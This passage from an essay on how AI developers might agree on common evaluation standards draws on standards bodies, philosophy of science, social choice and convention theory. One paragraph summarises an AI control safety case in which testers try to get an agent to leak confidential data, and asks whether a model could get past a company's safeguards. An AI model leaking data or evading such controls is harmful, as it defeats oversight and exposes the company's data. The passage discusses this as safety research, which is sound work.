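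Stix and Maas accept that these agreements can be brittle and call them a stopgap, but still defend them. They advise keeping agreements close to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named tests. A promise to "ensure responsible AI development" would only hide the disagreement. A specific rule makes clear what everyone accepted, but it covers fewer situations. Developers could prepare for new cases by deciding in advance who will rule on them, or by giving the agreement an expiry date. Neither requires shared reasons. Shared reasons would not settle every new case, because two companies that both fear misuse can still disagree about whether their own staff might misuse a model.

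Stix and Maas concede that agreeing quickly on one policy could also prevent a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. They also admit that their proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying disagreements will last, and some people would dispute both assumptions.

### How standards bodies reach consensus

Technical committees have long dealt with disagreements like these. Yates and Murphy trace voluntary standard setting by consensus to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century. The method later became the basis of national standards bodies and of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The committees write standards that companies can adopt or ignore.

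ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission, define consensus as general agreement in which no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the committee must try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A member can therefore dislike a standard without blocking it, and members who accept the text don't have to agree on the reasons for it.

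Someone still has to decide which issues are substantial and which groups are important. If one of three large developers refused to accept a shared harness, its opposition would probably count, but the committee might record the same objection from a start-up and move on. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the chair of each working group decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus".

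Consensus can also be slow when companies have a lot of money at stake. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) models how standards committees work and tests the model's predictions on data from the IETF, which produced standards more slowly between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe links the slowdown to distributional conflict, or disagreement over who gains from a standard, which he traces to the rapid commercialisation of the internet.

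A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a company would earn $2 million more from its own version of a standard than from a rival's, and loses $200,000 for each month without any standard. It could afford to hold out for up to 10 months if doing so were certain to get its version adopted. If the market grows so that the advantage is worth $20 million and each month of delay costs $500,000, it could afford to hold out for up to 40 months. The company can hold out longer only because its advantage grew faster than the cost of waiting.

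Simcoe's finding is a reason to expect slow progress on AI evaluations, where a benchmark can help to sell a model. The comparison is inexact because computers that follow incompatible internet standards may be unable to communicate, whereas models tested in different ways still work. Developers therefore lose less by disagreeing, which might make them even slower to compromise. A technology's complexity and a committee's rules may also cause delay.

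### What the government institutes agreed

Governments have also tried to agree on how to evaluate AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has member bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of principles and open questions in February 2026.

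The members have different reasons for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US is pursuing the aims of its AI Action Plan, which include countering authoritarian influence. The UK became the network's coordinator, and its technology department, DSIT (2025), described the mission as making trust "the foundation of progress". These aims are compatible, but a government could easily hold one without the other.

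AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work, in principle;
- test a model at its best or under normal use, depending on the purpose;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
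- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and use realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Developers would probably not object to any of these in public. They would help readers of benchmark scores, because a company that followed the second would disclose its tasks, tools and number of runs. But two companies could follow all eight and still publish scores that nobody can compare. NIST called the result a "preliminary consensus".

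The network left five questions open, and by July 2026 individual members had published answers to three of them, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

| Open question | Answer from a member |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators with limited resources do first? | France: identify the decision that the results will inform, then start with light tests |
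| What should evaluators keep secret? | Canada: be open about aims and methods, but withhold details such as dangerous datasets |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should evaluators test whole systems instead of models alone? | Singapore: identify the relevant risks and build realistic test environments |

These are the views of individual institutes, not of the network. The network's guidance from the same month still describes what to do first as an open question.

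That guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is much more specific than the principles. For example, it advises evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance to use different questions for the final score. NAAIMES suggests setting aside 2 to 5 questions for exploration, then using 70 to 80 per cent for adjustments and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. On a 500-question test, that would leave 100 to 150 questions for the result, so a score of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points either way, compared with 3.5 points on the full set. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test would not need so many questions for adjustments.

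On comparability, NAAIMES separates scoring a model's answers from producing them. It recommends always scoring different models in the same way, but using the same prompts and settings only when that suits what evaluators want to learn. A prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do. This advice is sensible but does not settle the dispute between a developer that wants a shared harness and one that wants to use its own, since each could cite the passage that supports it.

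The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. NAAIMES excluded tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps people. It also excluded tests of agents, although it says many of the same practices apply to them, and AISI says agents will get particular attention next. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results either, so the members have not agreed on when a score should delay a release. They have made the most progress on how to run a test, where agreement requires the least compromise.

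### Borrowed authority

Abdu and Jacobs object that many AI evaluations get the benefits of a consensus procedure without going through one. In other industries, people agree on a standard and then use tests to check whether products meet it. AI companies often publish the test first, and policymakers then treat it as if it were the standard. Abdu and Jacobs call this the standards metaphor and argue that it makes a test look neutral, expert and suitable for everyone, even if a single company wrote it.

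The company may gain authority as well. OpenAI has described itself as "leading the way in safety" and cited its work on child safety, bias and elections. Abdu and Jacobs argue that writing tests on such subjects makes a company look like an expert in them, although they involve political and moral questions that computer scientists have no special qualification to answer. Because there are many tests and little agreement about which are appropriate, a company can choose the ones that suit it.

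They recommend agreeing on standards before evaluations, and agreeing on both through a procedure that represents the public. They think making evaluations more like standards would not be enough, because it could give evaluations even more authority while hiding the political choices in them.

One reply is that formal standards are less pure than this contrast suggests. Abdu and Jacobs themselves note that companies have used standards for marketing, and that powerful companies may promote complicated standards to keep competitors out. A consensus procedure makes such behaviour harder but does not prevent it. A committee can also agree on an inaccurate test.

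Agreeing on a standard may also be impractical before anyone has a test, because developers cannot sensibly set a maximum failure rate until they can measure failures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that funding it would help make a testing and auditing regime effective. Abdu and Jacobs see this as an argument for delaying regulation, but it can also be read as a description of what regulation would need in order to work. If Simcoe is right about commercial stakes, waiting for consensus could leave developers without a common test for years.

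A test can also gain some authority through use. Outsiders could run SWE-bench Verified, for example, and look for faults. This argument is much weaker for a safety test that a company writes, runs on its own models and keeps private. Outsiders cannot check the result, and if the company treats a pass as permission to release the model, the people who bear the risk have had no say in what counts as a pass.

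## How a shared scientific paradigm decides which tests count

People trained in the same science often agree on what counts as a good result before making any formal decision about it. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, used the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for what such a community shares. If AI developers share a paradigm, they may find it easier to agree on common tests, though perhaps only because they all leave out the same things.

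### Exemplars and shared values

Two parts of a paradigm matter most for evaluation. The first is its exemplars, which are concrete problems with accepted solutions. Physics students learn Newton's laws largely by working through standard problems, such as a pendulum or a ball on a slope, and then learning to see new problems as similar to those. This teaches them what a proper question and a proper answer look like, often without an explicit rule.

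The second part is a set of values for judging theories. In a 1977 essay, Kuhn listed five:

- accuracy: the theory's predictions agree with observations;
- consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories;
- scope: it explains more than the observations that prompted it;
- simplicity: it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unrelated;
- fruitfulness: it leads to new discoveries.

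Kuhn thought that scientists could share all five values and still rationally choose different theories, because there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice". They may interpret a value such as simplicity differently. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but calculating a planet's position took just as much work. Scientists may also disagree about how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy.

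### Okasha's argument

The philosopher Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated Kuhn's problem as an election. The argument has four premises:

1. Each criterion ranks the rival theories, as a voter ranks candidates. Simplicity, for example, ranks them from the simplest to the most complicated.
2. Scientists need a rule that turns these rankings, and no other information, into one overall ranking.
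3. An acceptable rule satisfies Arrow's conditions. It handles every combination of rankings, prefers a theory that is better on every criterion, compares two theories without regard to any others, and never lets one criterion always decide.
4. Scientists often choose among three or more theories.

Okasha's argument, which uses Arrow's theorem, implies that there is no acceptable rule for choosing between theories. Kuhn had concluded that there were too many acceptable rules and no way to pick one. Okasha's result is a greater threat to the idea that scientists choose rationally.

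The argument also applies within a single company. A developer that judges tests by realism, repeatability and cost has to combine three rankings into one before it can tell other developers which test it prefers, whereas voting theory usually takes each voter's ranking as given.

Okasha considers two simple ways to avoid Arrow's theorem. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, which is what Kuhn's own examples mostly involve, but a climate scientist may have to compare many models. Scientists could also let accuracy decide and use simplicity only to break ties. But data contain errors, and a complicated theory can fit the errors along with the facts, which makes its later predictions worse. Marcel Weber proposed fruitfulness as the deciding criterion instead. Stegenga (2015) replies in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that a criterion can matter more than the others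 without always overruling them.

### Richer measurements

Okasha prefers to reject the second premise and use Amartya Sen's idea of drawing on richer information than rankings alone. The Akaike criterion, a statistical method for choosing between models, does this. It measures fit by log-likelihood (a number that rises as the data become more probable under the model) and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −20 and a parabola with three has −19.5. Their scores are −22 and −22.5, so the line wins. If the parabola's log-likelihood were −18, its score would be −21 and it would win. In both cases the line is simpler and the parabola fits better, so a rule that used only those rankings would have to give the same answer both times.

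The criteria do not need a common unit if their scores are multiplied. Suppose one AI model solves 80 per cent of tasks at 3 tasks a minute, and another solves 60 per cent at 5 a minute. Multiplying the two numbers puts the second model ahead whichever unit of speed is used. Adding them gives a result that depends on the unit: the first model leads by 83 to 65 with speed in tasks per minute, but the second leads by 360 to 260 with speed in tasks per hour. The ranking from multiplication depends only on the percentage differences between the models' scores on each criterion, and Okasha cites a proof that these differences are enough to avoid Arrow's result if no score is negative.

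But this brings back Kuhn's problem, because someone could subtract two points per parameter instead of one, or give accuracy more weight than speed, and still satisfy all the conditions. Statisticians have arguments for particular formulas, but Okasha leaves open whether any formula is uniquely correct.

Stegenga objects that scientists rarely have such measurements. In the 1940s, biologists disputed whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Even numerical measures can depend on convention. If one hypothesis misses four data points by 2 units each and another misses a single point by 3, the first does worse when the errors are squared (16 against 9) but better when they are raised to the fourth power (64 against 81).

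There is also no principled way to choose the list of criteria. Philosophers have proposed many lists besides Kuhn's, and splitting simplicity into economical mathematics and easy calculation would count it twice. The same thing can happen when developers choose a test. A company that wants a cheap one could give cost more weight by listing computing cost, staff cost and running time separately.

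In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, a reply to critics, Okasha (2015) agrees that rich measurements are available only in some cases and says that he claimed no more than this in 2011.

### Rankings that cannot occur

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that a rule for choosing between theories need not handle every combination of rankings, because some combinations cannot occur. New data can change which of two theories fits better, but not which is simpler. Some rankings by fit are also impossible. For example, the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best straight line, because every straight line is a parabola with one coefficient set to zero. In a small artificial model with seven theories and two criteria, Morreau counts at most 511 possible combinations of rankings, compared with more than 2.2 billion if every combination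 could occur.

Okasha admits overlooking this, but replies that Arrow's result also holds for many smaller sets of combinations. The economist John Weymark worked out a case with two criteria, one of them fixed, and no ties. An acceptable rule exists in this case, but among any three theories, one criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair.

Morreau also proves that the impossibility returns if the rule must treat all theories alike and the set of possible cases is "rich". A set is rich if every pattern of rankings of three items occurs for some three theories, which can differ from pattern to pattern. Twelve theories and 52 sets of data are enough in the artificial model. Whether real science is rich in this sense remains open.

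Developers who choose tests are probably in a similar position. A test's running cost may be fixed, but the next test may combine cost and realism differently, so a rule for all future tests would have to cover many combinations. Developers could avoid the problem by not weighing the criteria the same way for every test. Morreau sees nothing unscientific in weighing fit and simplicity differently in ecology and physics, and developers could likewise give cost less weight when a test concerns biological weapons.

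### Using more of the ranking, or asking for grades

Rizza (2014), in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, argues that the problem lies in how the rule uses the rankings, and so rejects independence. A ranking of three theories shows which one is in the middle, but a rule that compares each pair separately ignores this. The Borda count uses this information, and it avoids Stegenga's objection because it requires no new measurements. It has the same drawback as the developers' points vote, where a losing option could change the winner.

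In *Evaluating Competing Theories via a Common Language of Qualitative Verdicts*, Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015) replace rankings with verdicts from "very high" to "insufficient". A scientist gives each theory a verdict on each criterion, converts the verdicts to points and adds them up. Gaertner and Wüthrich argue that the verdicts are comparable across criteria because the scientist judges every criterion against the same project, such as building a more efficient engine. Their method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to scores. However, with equally spaced points, moving from "insufficient" to "just sufficient" counts as much as moving from "high" to "very high", and on a safety test it may matter far more.

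Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, keeps the grades but does without points. Infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy conditions like Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem recommends majority judgment, the median-grade method, partly because it limits the effect of a mistaken grade. In one example, an astronomer around 1600 grades two theories:

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
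|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

Both theories have a median grade of Good, and Ptolemy's wins the tie because its other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's wins. Two astronomers could agree on every grade and on the method of combining them, and still disagree about which theory is better because they give simplicity different weights.

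A group has to make a further choice. Suppose three developers grade two tests on realism, repeatability and cost, in that order:

| | Test A | Overall | Test B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | Good, Good, Fair | Good | Good, Good, Fair | Good |
| Developer 2 | Good, Fair, Good | Good | Good, Fair, Fair | Fair |
| Developer 3 | Fair, Fair, Fair | Fair | Fair, Good, Fair | Fair |
| Group's grade on each criterion | Good, Fair, Fair | Fair | Good, Good, Fair | Good |

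If the group takes the median of the developers' overall grades, A gets Good and B gets Fair, so A wins. If it first settles on a grade for each criterion, as in the bottom row, B wins. The grades come from Boyer-Kassem's example about scientists and theories, and the reversal resembles the discursive dilemma.

Grading by criterion gives the group reasons it can publish, but Boyer-Kassem notes that it works only if all members define the criteria the same way, which limits the value judgments they can express. Funding agencies keep the definitions uniform by writing them themselves. Combining overall grades lets each member use its own criteria, and Boyer-Kassem prefers it as the default.

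*Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* argues that taking seriously the subjective elements Kuhn saw in scientists' choices removes the threat entirely. Okasha thinks several explanations may each be partly right: scientists sometimes choose between only two theories, sometimes have rich measurements, and sometimes face only a few possible combinations of rankings.

### Benchmarks as exemplars

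AI benchmarks closely parallel Kuhn's idea, though this is an inference, since he did not write about them. A benchmark presents a concrete problem and defines what counts as solving it. On SWE-bench Verified, programming means changing code so that automated tests pass, and progress means solving more tasks. Writing maintainable code is also part of programming, but it does not directly affect the score.

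Researchers learn a method as well as a problem from Kuhn's exemplars, but a benchmark leaves the method open. So researchers who disagree completely about how to build AI can compete on the same benchmark, which may be why benchmarks spread so easily.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) use interviews and computational analysis to trace the history of benchmarking in AI. Until the 1980s, researchers judged progress mainly through peer review and theoretical debate. After disappointing results, funders cut their support. The US government then steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest, and researchers began competing to make the most accurate predictions on shared datasets. Koch and Peterson argue that this made it easier to recruit talent and recognise success, but also discouraged research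 that did not promise higher scores. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, in which most of the field pursues one approach, very large neural networks.

In *Value-Laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argue that a successful type of model changes how researchers judge models. Neural networks work best with lots of data and computing power. As they became dominant, researchers paid more attention to tests under those conditions, which favoured neural networks further. Dotan and Milli add that such tests carry political values, because they give little weight to privacy or energy use and favour organisations that can afford the computing power.

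Both works are better evidence that benchmarks and methods developed together than that benchmarks caused the monoculture. Neural networks also became dominant because they worked well in products. Historical evidence cannot show what researchers would have built under different tests.

### Three traditions in AI evaluation

AI developers and researchers do not currently share a single view of what a good evaluation is. At least three traditions compete:

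| | Capability scores | Social-science measurement | Safety arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How many tasks can the model do? | Does the test measure the intended concept? | Is the model safe enough for this use? |
| Usual result | A score for comparing models | A defined concept and a validated test | A structured argument with evidence |
| Typical fault | Leaked answers or broken tasks | A vague concept | A gap in the argument |

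OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified belongs to the first tradition. The company stopped using one benchmark but kept tracking progress with scores. Kuhn thought scientists normally respond to failures this way, repairing their tools and keeping the paradigm.

Hanna Wallach, Meera Desai and colleagues (2025) argue for the second tradition in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They want evaluators to start with a broad concept, such as reasoning, define it precisely, build a test for that definition, and only then collect scores. Critics can then challenge the definition separately from the test. Abdu and Jacobs similarly ask for agreement on standards before evaluations.

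The third tradition comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues outline an argument that an AI agent working inside a company will not leak confidential data. Testers try to make a model leak data in a simulated workplace. The argument depends on whether they brought out the model's full ability, whether the safeguards work as well in real use as in the simulation, and whether the developer extrapolated cautiously from the results.

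If a model completes 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, someone from the first tradition would compare this with the previous model's score. Someone from the second would ask whether the tasks represent hacking ability, and someone from the third would ask whether a model with that ability could get past a particular company's safeguards. All three could agree on the result and still disagree about whether the evaluation was good.

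Early in his career, Kuhn gave a reason to expect such disputes to last. According to Gaertner and Wüthrich, he argued that rival paradigms have their own standards and solve different problems, so choosing between them also means deciding which problems matter most. The government institutes' network could not settle a question of this kind, which was whether an evaluation should start from a theory of harm.

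The three traditions can support one another, so calling them rival paradigms would be an exaggeration. A safety argument can cite a benchmark score, and is stronger if someone has checked what the benchmark measures. Developers may be able to combine the traditions by using each for a different decision.

### Whether a shared paradigm makes agreement easier

A shared paradigm could make agreement easier by giving developers similar preferences, so that the rankings that produce cycles rarely occur. A calculation suggests that sharing criteria is not enough. Suppose three developers agree on how three tests score on three criteria, from 0 to 2:

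| | Realism | Repeatability | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Test B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Test C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each developer gives 60 per cent of the weight to one criterion and 20 per cent to each of the others. Developer 1 cares most about realism and ranks the tests A, B, C, with totals of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. Developer 2 cares most about repeatability and ranks them B, C, A. Developer 3 cares most about cost and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three developers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though all three developers use the same criteria and agree on the facts.

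Now suppose that, under their paradigm, cost is not a scientific reason to prefer a test, and that the developers keep the relative weights they gave the other two criteria. Developer 1 still ranks the tests A, B, C and Developer 2 still ranks them B, C, A, but Developer 3 now ranks them B, A, C, so the cycle disappears and B wins.

With only two criteria, this kind of weighting can never produce a cycle if the number of developers is odd and there are no ties. If one test is more realistic and another more repeatable, developers who give realism more than a certain weight prefer the first, and the rest prefer the second. The developer with the median weight on realism is therefore always in the majority, so the group's ranking is the same as that developer's.

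This supports both the claim that a paradigm makes agreement easier and the objection that it does so by excluding criteria. In the example, Developer 3's new ranking is the middle one, so the group adopts it exactly. But C, Developer 3's first choice when cost counted, now comes last. The developers seem to agree more only because no one may raise cost, the criterion Developer 3 cares about most.

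The benchmark data that Gordienko and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. Sets of metrics that all measured accuracy almost always produced orderly rankings, while sets that also included speed or answer length often did not. This evidence concerns metrics that rank models, so applying it to developers who choose tests is an inference. That inference is difficult to check because companies rarely publish how they rank candidate standards.

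Developers sometimes have good reason to exclude a criterion. They should probably ignore how good a test makes their own models look, and a group that considered every possible criterion might never decide anything. But the choice of criteria can settle the result before the vote, much as control of the agenda can. If only developers make that choice, they may leave out harms to others, such as the energy use and loss of privacy that Dotan and Milli describe.

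A paradigm can also make agreement easier by leading developers to weigh the criteria similarly, without excluding any. If all three developers in the example gave realism 60 per cent of the weight, they would all choose A, and cost would still count. Training and common experience might bring their weights closer together, but commercial interests could keep them apart. Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers' weights have converged, since developers may also report the same test only because everyone else does.

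## Conventions and the spread of a common test

Developers who disagree about what makes a good test may still report results on the same one, because each expects the others to do so. The American philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of behaviour in *Convention* (1969). On his account, a group has a convention when nearly everyone acts in a certain way, expects the others to act that way, and prefers to do so as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. The members must all know these things, know that the others know them, and so on.

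One of Lewis's examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. The opposite rule would have worked equally well, but two people who both rang or both waited would not have been reconnected.

Benchmarks fit the definition only partly. A developer gains from reporting a test that its rivals also report, because buyers can then compare the models. But some tests measure ability better than others, and each company has tests that suit its own models, so developers care which one they share. (A safety test that could delay a release fits even less well, because a developer might lose by adopting it even if all its rivals did the same.)

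### Two developers and two harnesses

Suppose two developers each have their own harness. Both would gain from using the same one, but each would rather the other did the changing. In each cell of this table, the first number is Developer 1's gain and the second is Developer 2's:

| | Developer 2 uses harness A | Developer 2 uses harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 uses harness A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
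| Developer 1 uses harness B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both developers use harness A, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true of B. Either harness could therefore become the convention, but Developer 1 prefers A and Developer 2 prefers B. Developer 1 can expect to do better by switching to B only if it thinks the chance that Developer 2 will insist on B is above 75 per cent. If each expects the other to switch, both keep their own harness and get 1 point each, although sharing either harness would have given each at least 2.

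The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people solve such problems without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. It stood out, so each person could expect the other to think of it, even though it had no special merit as a meeting place. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

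He also tried a game much like the one in the table. Two players each named heads or tails. If both said heads, the first player got $3 and the second got $2. If both said tails, the amounts were reversed. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in the first position and 15 of the 22 in the second, although the second group would have earned more by matching on tails. Focal points do not always work this well. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that even tiny differences in payoffs could lead players to make different choices.

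Although developers can talk to each other, focal points may still help them settle disagreements. If they disagree about how many SWE-bench Verified tasks to run, the full set of 500 is an obvious choice. The others would need a reason to accept OpenAI's subset of 477.

### When a switch pays

With more developers, the benefit of a test depends on how many others use it. Let p be the share of developers using a new test, and suppose that everyone else uses the old one. The new test is worth a × p to each of its users, and the old test is worth b × (1 − p). A developer gains by switching when

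a × p > b × (1 − p), which means p > b / (a + b).

If a is 3 and b is 2, the share has to exceed 40 per cent. A switching cost of c raises this threshold to (b + c) / (a + b), so a cost of 0.5 raises it to 50 per cent. Above the threshold, each switch makes the next one more attractive. Below it, no developer switches, although each would gain 0.5 after costs if they all switched together.

The formula suits a large group, where one developer's choice hardly changes p. Suppose there are only three developers of equal size and one has already switched to the new test. If the second keeps the old test, two-thirds of the group use the old test, which is worth 1.33. If the second switches, two-thirds use the new test, which is worth 2, or 1.5 after subtracting 0.5 for switching. The second developer therefore switches, and the third has even more reason to follow. One developer can move the whole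 group, but it gets 0.5 instead of 2 until another follows.

Developers also differ in how much of the group must switch to a new test before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much such thresholds can matter. Suppose five developers will switch once at least 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the group have done so. The first switches unprompted, the second switches because the share has reached 20 per cent, and so on until all five have switched. If the second developer's threshold were 25 per cent, only the first would ever switch. Somebody who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the new test had almost no support.

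### Lock-in

Economists call it lock-in when a group stays with an option mainly because its members have already adopted it. In 1985, Paul David gave the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. David argued that a better keyboard could not displace it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a much better keyboard was weak. An old standard's persistence does not prove that anyone would be better off with another.

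W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance can decide which option wins. Suppose developers choose between two tests one at a time, in random order. Half of them value the first test 3 points more than the second, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each earlier user adds 1 point to a test's value. Once one test has four more users than the other, every later developer chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer the other test. A few early choices can therefore permanently decide which test becomes the standard, even if it is the worse one.

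Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 whether companies could get stuck with a standard that all of them wanted to leave. They found that this cannot happen if the companies have the same preferences and know it. The last company would follow if all the others had switched, so the one before it can safely switch, and so on back to the first.

Companies can stay with an old standard that they would all prefer to replace if they don't know what the others want. A company that strongly favors the change will switch even at the risk of being alone, but one that moderately favors it will wait for another to start. If all of them are only moderately in favor, nobody starts. Talking solves this problem when the companies agree, since they can discover that they all want the change. Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make a switch less likely when the companies disagree.

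### Committees and markets

In 1988, Farrell and Saloner compared three ways for two firms to settle on a standard when each prefers its own. In a committee, the firms negotiate before either commits. In a market, each can irrevocably adopt its own standard and hope that the other follows. In a mixture of the two, the firms negotiate, but either may also adopt its own standard without an agreement.

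The payoffs from the two harnesses show the trade-off. Suppose each developer has a 50 per cent chance of pressing for its own harness in each round. If only one presses, the other adopts that harness. If neither does, they try again. If both press, they meet again in the committee, but in the market they remain incompatible permanently because both have committed themselves.

| | Market | Committee |
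|---|---|---|
| Chance of a common harness in the end | 67% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.33 | 2 |
| Average gain per developer, before the cost of delay | 2 points | 2.5 points |

The committee is better unless a developer loses more than 0.75 points with each round. The 50 per cent figure is only an assumption. Real companies would probably insist more often in a committee, where a clash only delays them, and this would slow the committee further. Farrell and Saloner worked out how firms would behave in each case and found that the committee still did better than the market. The mixture of the two did better than the committee, because a firm can end a deadlock by going ahead and the negotiations make it less likely that both firms will do so at once.

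The model has two firms that know the options and want to agree. It leaves out the quality of the standard, outsiders' interests and the possibility that committee members will hide problems with a test they all like. In AI, individual companies and research groups have mostly set benchmarks in the market, by publishing a test and waiting to see who used it.

### Experiments with names

In the economic models, companies can see how many others use each option. Other researchers study whether a group can form a convention when its members see only their own encounters. *The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) reviews work on how populations reach agreement without a central institution.

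Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested this online in 2015, with groups of 24 to 96 people. In each round, two players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Nobody had a reason to seek agreement across the whole group or knew how large it was. The whole group settled on one name when any two players could meet, but several names usually survived in different parts of the group when each player could meet only the same four others.

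Models differ on whether local coordination alone leads to agreement. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* describes a model of opinions in which local coordination without any institution did not. The researchers warn against comparing theories and experiments too freely when some concern words and others drawings or opinions.

Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues then studied how a minority can overturn a convention. They paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm, and once a group had one, they introduced confederates who pushed for another, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Confederates who made up less than about 25 per cent of a group failed. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports that minorities that reached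 the critical size consistently overturned the established behaviour.

Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this figure with the 51 per cent that standard economic theory would require. The formula above also gives a threshold of 50 per cent when the two options are equally good and switching is free. A smaller minority can succeed because players judge from a few recent encounters. A player who happens to meet several confederates in a row may switch and then influence others, while the confederates never switch.

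Centola and colleagues expected the threshold to vary with the setting, and studies outside the laboratory have given very different figures. Some put it at 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, while others found that 0.3 per cent of a population could set off a change in language or behaviour.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeated the naming game with language models. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters. Each copy remembered its last five encounters, and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. Three of the four models tested agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies of Llama 3 also reached agreement.

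The groups favoured some letters even when individual copies did not. With only Q and M to choose from, none of the models showed a clear initial preference, but groups of Llama 3 copies and groups of Llama 3.1 copies settled on M in all 40 runs for each model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet copies chose M in 26 of 40 runs. For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the imbalance to how copies responded to their first few successes and failures.

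They then started some groups with full agreement on one letter and added copies that always used the other. The number needed to overturn the convention varied greatly:

| Model | Size of group | Needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

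Groups of Llama 3.1 copies abandoned Q without any pressure. The results for Llama 3 come from only three runs, with a shorter memory, so comparing it with the others is risky. But for all three Llama models, overturning M took more copies than overturning Q, so the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention can depend heavily on the convention. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overturning either letter took the same number of copies.

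### From names to AI companies

A handful of large AI companies differs from these groups in almost every important respect. In the naming games, no option was better than another, and players met one anonymous partner at a time and could not negotiate. AI companies know each other, publish their choices and care which test wins. A threshold of 25 per cent also means little for five companies, because it falls between one company and two. *Evolution of language*, which studied naming at eBay, says more generally that results from small laboratory studies are hard to apply to the real world.

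Companies know more than the players, but this may not help them agree faster. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) asked pairs of people to match colours on touch screens. Pairs formed conventions by ranking the colours and always choosing the higher-ranked one. Some participants could see their partner's screen or knew beforehand how the task worked, and this extra information delayed the conventions. Choosing colours is very different from choosing a benchmark, so the result mainly shows that information does not always help.

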